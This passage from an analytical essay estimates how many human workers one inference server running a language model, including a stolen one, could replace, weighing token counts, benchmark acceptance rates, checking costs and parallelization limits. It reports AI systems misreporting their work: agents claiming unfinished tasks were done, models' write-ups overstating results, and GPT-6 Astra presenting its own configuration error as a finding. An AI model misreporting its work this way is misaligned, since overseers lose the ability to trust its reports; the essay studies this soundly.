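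At Brysbaert's rate for non-fiction, the total falls to 89,000. Even that is probably high for an engineer, who may spend an hour on 50 lines of difficult code and then scan thousands of lines of test output in a minute. Two hours of reading at the same rate would be about 38,000 tokens. The median coding-agent request has 142,000 input tokens, most of them repeated, which is close to the most a person could read in a whole day.

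There is no agreed figure for how much code an engineer writes in a day, and a precise one would not mean much because the count depends on the programming language, whether tests are included, and how much of the code survives review. If a line of code averages about ten tokens, 50 to 200 finished lines a day equal 500 to 2,000 tokens. An engineer typing at average speed could type 2,000 tokens in about half an hour.

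Counting finished code would give some of an engineer's most valuable days a score close to zero. An engineer may spend a day finding a fault and then fix it by changing one line, or improve a program by deleting a thousand lines. Design discussions and decisions not to build something may produce no code. The count would also give a high score to someone who writes long programs that others later have to repair.

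### Researchers

An 8,000-word research paper takes 34 minutes to read at the average speed and about an hour at Carver's rate for memorising. Checking a proof in it or trying to reproduce its method may take days. Counts of articles read do not reflect this difference, because a quick look and a line-by-line check may each count as one article.

A person who reads for one to three hours a day would cover 19,000 to 57,000 tokens. The hours are an assumption and will be wrong for many fields. A historian may read all day in an archive, while a biologist may spend the day at the bench and read very little.

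Published text is a tiny part of what a researcher produces. A researcher who wrote one or two 8,000-word papers a year alone would average 36 to 73 words, or about 50 to 100 tokens, on each of 220 working days. Co-authors would reduce each person's share. Grant applications, peer reviews, lecture notes and discarded drafts add a lot of text, most of which is not included in publication counts.

Token counts don't measure experimental work well. A researcher has to choose a question, build or repair equipment, wait for results and decide whether an odd measurement is a discovery or a fault. A successful experiment may add only a single number to a table, and a failed one may produce no paper even if it saves colleagues months of effort.

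### Tokens per day

The table below combines the measured rates with the assumed hours and outputs above. No row comes from a survey of the occupation it describes, so the ranges show the likely scale but are not a reliable way to rank the three jobs.

The figure in the typing column, 3,000 words a day, is also an assumption. It covers everything a person types, including messages, notes, drafts and finished text, and equals about an hour of typing at the average speed. The lower figure for thought counts inner speech at 260 words per minute for 23% of the day, and the higher figure is Epoch AI's. Both are the same for every occupation, because the studies of inner speech do not separate people by job.

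This section leaves out meetings and briefings. At 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for an instructional talk, an hour of transcribed speech would be about 13,000 tokens. Three hours of meetings could contain as much text as two hours of reading.

The columns also overlap, since many people hear the words in their heads as they read. Reading, typing and inner speech add up to 60,000 to 140,000 tokens a day if we ignore the overlap and use the lower figure for thought. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is roughly two to four times as much. People produce far less finished text, and dividing a node's output by that amount instead of by 240,000 would multiply the number of workers by 120 to 4,800.

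| Occupation | Read | Typed, including messages and drafts | Finished text | Thought, if inner speech counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | 57,000 to 95,000 | about 4,000 | 130 to 670 | 38,000 to 240,000 |
| Software engineer | 38,000 to 89,000 | about 4,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 38,000 to 240,000 |
| Researcher | 19,000 to 57,000 | about 4,000 | 50 to 100 | 38,000 to 240,000 |

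## Converting tokens into workers

To convert a node's tokens into workers, we need a value for *C*, the number of model tokens that replace one person's working day. People have estimated *C* in five ways: from the text a person handles, the speed of human thought, the time a person needs for a task, the tokens employees already use, and the arithmetic a brain performs. The table applies each method to the same three cases as before: DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight H200s (low), and Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s at 50 tokens per second per user (middle) and at peak output (high). All three cases assume the node runs at full load for 24 hours.

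| Rule | One worker-day equals | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text read | 76,000 input tokens | 11,000 | 29,000 | 82,000 |
| Text typed | 4,000 output tokens | 25,000 | 68,000 | 190,000 |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 output tokens | 420 | 1,100 | 3,200 |
| Tokens per task | 0.8 to 8 million output tokens | 13 to 125 | 34 to 340 | 96 to 960 |
| Employee use, at Meta's rate | about 1 million output tokens | 100 | 270 | 770 |
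| Brain arithmetic | 10^15 operations per second | 1 to 5 | 5 to 32 | 5 to 32 |

In the middle case, the same server is worth anywhere from 5 to 68,000 people.

### Text volume

An analyst who reads for four hours at the average speed gets through about 76,000 tokens. The middle node takes in 2.2 billion tokens a day, the same amount that 29,000 such analysts read. It writes the same amount that 68,000 people type. Measured by finished reports alone, it would match 400,000 to 2 million analysts.

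The reading figure is a reasonable guide for a few jobs. Suppose an agency has captured two billion tokens of documents and wants each document sorted by subject. The model has to read every document once and write a few words about it, so the node could finish in about a day.

For most work, though, a model uses far more text than a person would. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In an eight-hour run, the agents used on average about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. By the text-volume rule, one such run counts as about 380 readers or 125 typists, although it was one attempt at a task that the experimenters also gave to one human expert.

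Most of the input is the agent's own repeated history, and much of the output is reasoning, tool calls and code that the agent runs once and discards. The same is probably true of chatbots. Epoch AI assumed an average ChatGPT message of 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Few of the answers people see are that long, so most of those tokens would have to be hidden reasoning. The text-volume rule therefore counts the model's drafts but not a person's discarded thoughts, because those are never typed.

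### Thinking speed

Comparing output tokens with human thought removes that mismatch, because both counts then include reasoning. At 240,000 tokens per worker-day, the middle node matches about 1,100 people.

The estimate of how many tokens a person thinks in a day is weak, as the studies of inner speech showed. Using the lower estimate of 38,000 tokens a day would raise the count to about 7,100 workers. That increase would come from assuming that people think in fewer words, not from the node doing more useful work. The conversion also treats every word as equally productive.

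The AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress, assumes that humans think faster. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), puts human thinking speed at 10 words per second, or about 384,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, the middle node is equivalent to 700 workers, and the range across the three cases is 260 to 2,000.

Dean estimates the number of model copies and their speed separately. He forecasts that in early 2027 a leading company will run 300,000 copies for research, each at 230 tokens per second, or about 17 times human thinking speed. Together they would think as fast as about 5 million people. Dean assumes hardware with the memory bandwidth of 800,000 H100s for this, so every eight H100s would match about 52 people thinking around the clock, or 155 workers on eight-hour shifts. Eight B300s have a little over twice the bandwidth and would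 match about 350 workers.

That is half of the 700 above, mainly because Dean assumes a much larger model. It has 10 trillion parameters and uses the equivalent of all of them for each token, while Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion. Such a model would not fit on one node, so 350 is one node's share of a larger system's total. Dean assumes the chips run at their full rated bandwidth, though nodes achieve about 30% of it.

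The number of copies is a poor measure of the workforce because an operator can run fewer copies at a higher speed. In Dean's example, 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with about 11 times the bandwidth of an eight-B300 server, could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies each think roughly 100 times as fast as a person, but together they produce only a fifteenth as many tokens as the slow ones.

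Converting tokens into workers by thinking speed assumes that a model token does as much work as a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts this, pointing out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. On software tasks, models need more tokens than human thinking time would suggest.

### Tokens per task

Converting from finished tasks avoids the question of how people think. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. Epoch AI multiplied GPT-5's token use on one-hour tasks of this kind by eight to get its worker-day of 0.8 to 8 million tokens. Dividing the middle node's 270 million output tokens by that range gives 34 to 340 workers.

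It is not entirely clear whether this range includes input tokens. Epoch AI priced all of the tokens as output, at $10 per million, which gives $1 to $10 per task, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer's hour. But the run data behind METR's measurements give only a combined total of input and output for each run. In eight hours, the RE-Bench agents used 0.5 million output tokens and 29.5 million tokens in total, and Epoch AI's 0.8 to 8 million lies between the two. If some of the tokens in Epoch AI's range were input, each task used less output and the node would match more than 34 to 340 workers.

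METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its human times on people with about five years of relevant experience on average but little or no knowledge of the particular project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. If an employee experienced with the project would take half as long, the node matches half as many of those employees as newcomers.

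Multiplying by eight also assumes that eight one-hour tasks equal a day's work. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that METR would expect it to succeed half the time on tasks of that length. It would have failed most tasks that take a person a full day, so Epoch AI's worker-day consists of eight separate one-hour tasks. Newer models can do longer tasks, but METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

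Costs provide a check on the token figures. Milkweed quotes METR's finding that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer earning $143.61 an hour would be paid for the same task. From METR's data, Milkweed estimates that an hour of expert work costs about $6 in model fees, which would rent an H100 for half an hour. Eight H100s would then do the work of 16 people at any moment, or 48 worker-days in 24 hours. This estimate is for an older chip and depends on a rental price of about $12 an hour. At a lower price, $6 would rent more chip time, so each hour of work would seem to need more hardware and the estimated number of workers would fall.

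*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) lists tasks that analysts at SemiAnalysis gave to agents, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards, and compares the token bill with the cost of human labour. On a rough reading of these examples, work that would take an analyst eight hours cost $7 to $30 in tokens. SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $0.99 per million tokens, so a day of analyst work took about 7 to 30 million tokens.

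The cost per hour, about $1 to $4, is at the lower end of Epoch AI's range, but the token count looks much higher because it includes cached input. SemiAnalysis' coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and more than 90% of the input comes from the cache. At those ratios, an analyst-day contains roughly 0.7 to 3 million tokens of fresh (uncached) input and 23,000 to 100,000 tokens of output. Fresh input therefore limits the middle node, which could process enough of it for about 730 to 3,100 analyst-days.

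That estimate is optimistic because it ignores the memory that long histories take up, which matters a great deal for larger models. A B300 server running Kimi K3 on agent tasks processes about 4.2 billion tokens a day, including cached input, which would be enough for 140 to 600 analyst-days. The examples may also be unusually favourable, since the company chose them and estimated the human labour itself.

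The cost of a day's work may also be a poor guide to the cost of a longer project. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that when people do the work, cost is nearly proportional to length, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. METR (2026) tested whether the cost of agents' work scales in the same way, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated from their answers that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

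METR then ran six agents from the contest record of March 2026 to estimate the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than an agent for the same money. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. The two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found genuine improvements. But the highest estimate, $3,000, buys only about 20 hours of human work. Producing as many tokens as 340 engineers would therefore not be enough for a node to match their work on this problem.

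The agents also needed computing power to test their ideas. They had continuous use of four H100 servers for this, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, but someone with a single node would still have to stop the agents to run experiments of this kind.

### Tokens that employees use

In early 2026, a Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by the number of tokens they used (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days among roughly 85,000 workers (Fortune, 2026). That is about 700 million tokens per person, or 32 million per working day.

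Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for each output token and estimated that Meta used about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. The middle node could supply about 270 employees at that rate. With the 300-to-1 ratio from SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, the estimate of Meta's use would fall to about 100,000 output tokens per employee per working day.

The table compares this with figures for other companies. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) gives typical spending on Anthropic's Claude Code and reports Uber's monthly cap of $1,500 per employee. The conversion assumes 22 working days a month and, where only spending is known, the $0.99 average price.

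| Users | Reported use per person | Tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Average Claude Code developer | $150 to $250 a month | 7 to 11 million |
| Meta employees | 700 million tokens in 30 days | 32 million |
| Uber employees at the cap | $1,500 a month | about 70 million |
| SemiAnalysis employees | just under 5 billion tokens a month | about 230 million |

The middle node would supply enough tokens for about 100 employees at SemiAnalysis' rate and mix of use. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which Epoch AI converts to 5 million output tokens at the prices of Claude Opus 4.7. The node could supply 54 engineers using that many tokens a day.

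None of these is a number of workers replaced, because the employees are still there. To estimate the extra work, we would need to know how much more each person gets done:

extra workers = employees supplied × (productivity multiplier − 1)

If tokens doubled the output of the 270 Meta employees that one node supplies, the node would add the work of 270 people. A 10% increase would add the work of 27. METR cites self-reported estimates of roughly twofold and fourfold gains among people doing AI research, but urges great caution in interpreting them. Fortune quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive. That multiplier comes from one exceptional user and would not apply to 270 average ones.

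People can also use many tokens without doing much useful work. Huang and colleagues report that Meta employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by setting agents to research for hours just to use up tokens. The heaviest user used about 280 billion tokens in 30 days, or 9.3 billion a day, which is more than two B300 servers could process with Kimi K3. Developers quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described massive waste and said the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work.

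Even useful tokens may not replace human work. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* describes AI work that nobody would have paid a person to do. When the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people order one before every project. SemiAnalysis' employees each use about 230 million tokens per working day. At 7 to 30 million tokens per analyst-day, that would equal the work of 8 to 32 additional analysts per employee. Some of it is probably work that the company would otherwise have skipped, which may partly explain why the estimate is so high.

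AI spending per employee varies far too much between companies to determine how many tokens count as one worker. Among customers of the corporate-card company Ramp, Huang and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile company spent almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, while the median company spent $136. A server that supplied one employee at the first company could supply about 660 at the second.

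Estimates of Meta's bill differ widely too. The Pragmatic Engineer puts the 30-day total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. At SemiAnalysis' average price, the same tokens would cost about $60 million. To estimate Meta's computing needs from its spending, we would have to know how much of the input was cached.

### Brain arithmetic

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, without counting tokens. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain. It estimates OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 10^25 operations a day, after allowing for the chips' low efficiency. Dividing this by the brain's daily total gives around 100,000 workers.

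Eight B300s are rated at about 108 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, so they would match 108 brains at full speed. Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which lowers the estimate to between 5 and 32 brains. This assumes that the brains, like the server, work 24 hours a day. Counting only an eight-hour working day would triple the estimate to between 16 and 97 workers.

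The number is low because today's models need far less arithmetic than the brain does by this estimate. Kimi K2.6 performs about 64 billion operations per token, excluding attention. At Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought, about 8.3 tokens per second, that is roughly 0.5 trillion operations per second, or about 1/1,900 of the brain figure. The brain rule assumes that a model needs as much arithmetic as the brain to do a person's work, but models already complete many tasks with much less.

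The rule also counts the server as the same number of people whether it runs a small, weak model or a large, capable one. That may be acceptable in a forecast about systems nobody has built yet, but it is little use for a server whose output we can measure. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the brain figure is very uncertain.

### Epoch AI's combined estimate

Epoch AI based its estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI on 19 trillion tokens a day, a figure it drew from two separate calculations. One divided OpenAI's computing power by the arithmetic GPT-5 probably needs per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for customers who use the model through its programming interface, which gave 20 trillion.

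Epoch AI then mixed the thinking-speed and task rules because it did not know how many human tokens one GPT-5 token is worth and expected the answer to vary by task. The median is therefore a compromise between two quite different assumptions. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of about 750.

OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would fill 60,000 eight-chip servers, so the median is about 120 workers per server, with an interval of 7 to 5,000. The token estimate is about 320 million a day per server, close to the 270 million measured for the middle case. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since the chips differ and nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-5's size.

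The brain-based figure of 100,000 workers is 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million, although Epoch AI puts the gap at about 500 times. The gap is that large only when the comparison is with the 80 million workers estimated from thinking speed alone.

### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how far each choice can move the number of workers.

| Choice | Alternatives | Change in the count |
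|---|---|---|
| Whether cached input counts as work | 61 billion tokens a day, or 280 to 560 million of output, for V4 Pro agents on eight B300s | 110 to 220 times |
| Brain arithmetic or thinking speed | 5 to 32 workers, or 1,100 | 35 to 220 times |
| Typed text or thought | 4,000 or 240,000 tokens per day | 60 times |
| Thought or finished tasks | 240,000 or 0.8 to 8 million tokens per day | 3 to 33 times |
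| Input tokens per output token in company figures | 25 or 300 | 12 times |
| Tokens per one-hour task | 100,000 or 1 million | 10 times |
| Amount of human thought in a day | 38,000 or 384,000 tokens | 10 times |
| Node and model | low or high case | 8 times |
| Hours the node runs | 8 or 24 | 3 times |

Counting cached input as work has the largest effect, but it is easy to avoid. The next two choices concern how to define a worker, and more server benchmarks would not settle them.

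Hardware and software matter less than the number of tokens per task, though sometimes only slightly less. Nishball and colleagues report that software changes raised DeepSeek R1's throughput on the B300 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second per chip. Some of that gain requires spreading the model over more chips than one server has. For a single server, the tenfold range in tokens per task is about as large as the difference in throughput between old and new hardware.

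Tokens per task is the best of the five rules for a node doing analysis or engineering, because it is the only one that starts from completed work. It gives 34 to 340 workers for the middle case. Epoch AI's scaled-down median of 120 and Milkweed's 48 both fall inside that range, although they describe older chips. The SemiAnalysis examples suggest that the count for routine analyst work could reach the low thousands on a model the size of Kimi K2.6. A stolen model as large as Kimi K3 would lower the count. At the 48 million output tokens a day that Umans measured for K3 on one B300 server, the task rule gives only 6 to 60 workers.

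## Why a token count overstates or understates useful work

The worker counts so far, such as 34 to 340 for the middle case, assume that everything a node attempts is good enough to use, which is often untrue. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test of agents on workplace tasks in which one set-up used 763 million tokens, at a cost of $630, and succeeded on only 2.9% of the hardest assignments. Under the equal-tokens rule, those tokens would count as about 3,200 days of human work. Many were probably cached input, since the average price was only 83 cents per million tokens, but excluding cached input would not change the success rate. The test dates from July 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

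A token count can also understate useful work. For a few dollars, a model now does some scientific calculations that would take a leading expert up to a day and that no number of ordinary staff could do.

### From attempted work to accepted work

A better measure counts only the work that someone accepts, and subtracts the time people spend checking it:

useful worker-days = attempted worker-days × share accepted − worker-days spent checking

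An attempted worker-day is a set of tasks that would take one person eight hours. The share accepted is the part that meets the standard of whoever needs the work. Dividing by the number of attempted worker-days gives *q*, the discount for quality in the formula for workers per node:

*q* = share accepted − checking time per attempted worker-day

Checking time is also measured in worker-days, so an hour counts as 0.125 worker-days. Suppose a node attempts 100 worker-days of tasks and people check all of them, catching every fault. The table shows the useful worker-days that remain.

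| Share accepted | 15 minutes of checking per attempted day | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.9 | 77.5 | 65 |
| 50% | 46.9 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 16% | 12.9 | 3.5 | −9 |
| 3% | −0.1 | −9.5 | −22 |

Where the result is negative, the reviewers would get more done by doing the tasks themselves. They break even when checking takes the same share of an eight-hour day as the share of work they accept. If they accept 16% of the work, checking saves time only if it takes less than 16% of eight hours, or about 77 minutes, for each eight-hour day of work attempted.

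The table assumes that there are enough reviewers. At one hour per attempted day, checking 100 worker-days takes 12.5 people. A group with only five reviewers can check 40 of the 100, leaving 60 unread. At 50% acceptance, it gets 20 worker-days of usable work, or 15 after subtracting the reviewers' own time. A second node would add nothing for this group, but halving the checking time would raise the net gain from 15 to 35. Checking 340 worker-days a day, the top of the middle case's range, would take about 43 people at one hour per attempted day.

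Human work needs checking too, so a fair comparison subtracts only the extra time it takes to check the model's work rather than a person's. That extra time may be small in an office where several editors already review every report. A small group of thieves has no such editors, so the people it hoped to free for other work must do all the checking.

### How often people accept the work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

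*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The share accepted in the formula should be roughly zero, not 65%, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

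*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch AI tasks, and none met the standard for employees either. The tasks and the standard both come from this one organisation. However, Epoch AI now partly automates a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues had dropped from the first round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

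Work that fails such a test can still save time if someone repairs it. Suppose a person can fix a rejected draft in five hours but would need eight to write it from scratch. The draft then saves three hours, or 0.375 worker-days, before subtracting the time spent checking it. Repairing drafts is closer to how most offices use models today, but it requires a person for every draft.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 real freelance projects include 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the model's result with the one a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if the model's is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 automated 38 of the projects, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best model at the benchmark's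 release, less than a year earlier, had scored 2.5%.

Fable 5 could use up to 24 hours and $150 on each project. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in tokens. The actual cost is lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. Many RLI projects depend on visual design or operating professional software, so the 15.8% acceptance rate is a poor guide to how well a model would do an intelligence analyst's job.

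The results also make it harder to predict the discount from a task's length. METR treats longer tasks as harder in its time horizons, but on the RLI, models did not succeed less often on tasks that had taken the professional longer. They finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, and failed at short jobs such as transcribing music.

Two other benchmarks are closer to an analyst's work because they involve combining information from many files. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 tax assignments based on 1,789 files. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks, of which Fable 5 fully solved 3%.

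Such low rates partly reflect strict standards. Bove (2026) reports in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* that an MIT study of thousands of workplace tasks found models' work to be mostly just "minimally sufficient". A client paying for a tax return would reject such work, but someone who wants a rough idea of what is in a stolen archive might accept it. The *q* of the same output can therefore vary greatly between users.

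### Why models can't yet do the checking

An operator who is short of reviewers might use a second copy of the model to check the first. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and calibrated it on older models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, whereas people accepted 8.3%. Even if the judge had accepted every project that people did, more than half of the projects it accepted would have been below standard.

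In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI models are still weak at operating 3D software. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a reviewer decide which work to look at first. The Center for AI Safety also found that results improved when a critic agent reviewed each draft and the worker agent revised it.

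An agent's own report is an even weaker check. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests whole workflows across several office programs. In 72% of an Opus model's failures and 84% of GPT-5.4's, the agent reported that it had finished when it had not. Newer models may report this more accurately, but better models also tend to make mistakes that are harder to notice. The Decoder reports that weak models miss files or produce unusable results, while strong ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when several sources are combined. As models improve, a larger share of their work is accepted, but finding the remaining errors can take longer.

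### Where a model does better than experts

Results were much better in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), where the questions had definite answers. It tested agents on 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers were marked wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

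Solving the whole set of problems cost less than $150 and replaced up to about 50 days of expert work. Comparing this with a number of ordinary workers makes little sense, because a hundred analysts without physics training would probably solve none of the problems. A node running a stolen model of this quality could give its owners an ability they could not get by hiring more people like their current staff.

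Checking is still a problem, because redoing a calculation by hand could take as long as doing it the first time. But since 98% of the answers are correct, the owners could skip most of the checking when an occasional error would do little harm.

Whole research projects cost more than single calculations. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, took an average of 1.7 hours per run and cost about $27, nine times the upper limit on the average cost in *TheoPhysEval*. One run in twenty cost more than $90. The average run produced about 180,000 output tokens, so the middle node's 270 million a day would be enough for about 1,500 runs. If a physicist needed two hours to assess each result, assessing a day's output would take 375 physicists a full working day.

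The strongest evidence in AI research comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight new tasks included selecting training data and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried it out. Each run had one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation, with a limit of 120 hours overall.

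The 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the comparison used the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, measured by the experimental computing time needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

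That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computation used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. So far, models have improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at exceeding it. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear score, which suit a model better than most research does.

### When the model has to find the idea

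Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method gave a much worse result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new technique that would improve a model as much as one from a recent human paper the agents had never seen. In the human technique, self-distillation policy optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

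Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a reader who relied on the summaries would have accepted failed work. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method, despite prior knowledge of it. These results concern a single invention, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

Another small study found a similar pattern. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

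These tests differ from *TasteVal* mainly in how much of the problem the model had to define for itself. Opus 5.5 beat experts when it had a fixed question and a score to improve, but most of the agents' work in *TasteVal* was not good enough when they had to invent a method or interpret a set of results. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so better models may account for part of the gap.

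### What more copies can't do

The formula counts 100 worker-days as the same amount of work whether or not the tasks depend on each other. But 100 people can't finish a 100-day project in one day if each step depends on the one before. This limits a node even more, because most of its output comes from running many requests at once.

Suppose a project would take one person 30 working days and its steps must be done in order. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker-day, it needs 24 to 240 million output tokens. The middle node can generate that many in 2 to 21 hours across all its requests, but a single agent running at 50 tokens per second would need 6 to 56 days, not counting time spent waiting for tools. On this project, the server does the work of between half a person and about five people, though it can match 34 to 340 people on separate tasks.

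Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research is especially hard to divide. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds little. Extra researchers help only if they work on different useful questions and can combine their results. Experiments also have to follow one another, since the result of one determines which to run next. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them.

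Trammell points out that copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so moving from human to machine researchers may bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. Nobody has measured the limit on that number. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and seeing when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

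A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law describes what happens when only part of a project gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If agents make 80% of a project 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only 4.8 times faster. If the remaining 20% is spent waiting for a laboratory or a committee, adding a second node barely shortens the project.

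Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 11 analysts each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if 11 copies of one model misread a document in the same way, they will all agree on the wrong answer. Trammell notes that this is a severe limitation today, although developers might eventually train copies to think more differently from one another than people do.

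Repeating an attempt is less useful than the average success rate suggests, because many failures come from tasks that the model can't do at all. For example, in a small test on 21 programming tasks for the web framework Rails, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026). With three runs per task, three of its five failures must have been on the same task. If failures had been independent, the chance of any task failing all three times would have been about 1%.

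Some work also needs information that computing cannot supply. One missing fact would have helped the analyst in Fingar's pipeline example more than extra time to think. A node can search the documents its owners already have, but people have to recruit a source, take a satellite picture or grow a culture in a laboratory. Many engineering jobs likewise require someone to look at the machine.

### Discounts for four kinds of work

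The table applies the formula to 100 attempted worker-days of each kind of work. The acceptance rates for engineering and assessments are close to the benchmark results above. The other rates and all the checking times are assumptions.

| Kind of work | Share accepted | Checking per attempted day | Useful worker-days out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents | 95% | 5 minutes | 94 |
| Well-specified engineering | 90% | 30 minutes | 84 |
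| Written assessments, used as delivered | 10% | 1 hour | −3 |
| Written assessments, with five-hour repairs | 10% | 1 hour | 31 |
| Open-ended research | 0 to 5% | 2 hours | −25 to −20 |

The discount reduces the middle case's 34 to 340 workers to 29 to 285 in engineering and 11 to 106 in assessments that people repair. Both ranges combine the speed of Kimi K2.6 with the quality of closed models, so they apply only if a stolen model runs about as fast as Kimi K2.6. They may be too high for K2.6 itself. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch AI's first round, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. In the Rails test, however, the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded in 90% of its runs, almost as many as Fable 5.1.

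Sorting documents needs the smallest discount because people can check a sample of the results. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen documents, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, whether the archive holds ten thousand documents or ten million. But a sample of 300 will probably miss an error that affects only a rare type of document, and every copy of the model may make the same error. This matters if the archive's owners are looking for those rare documents.

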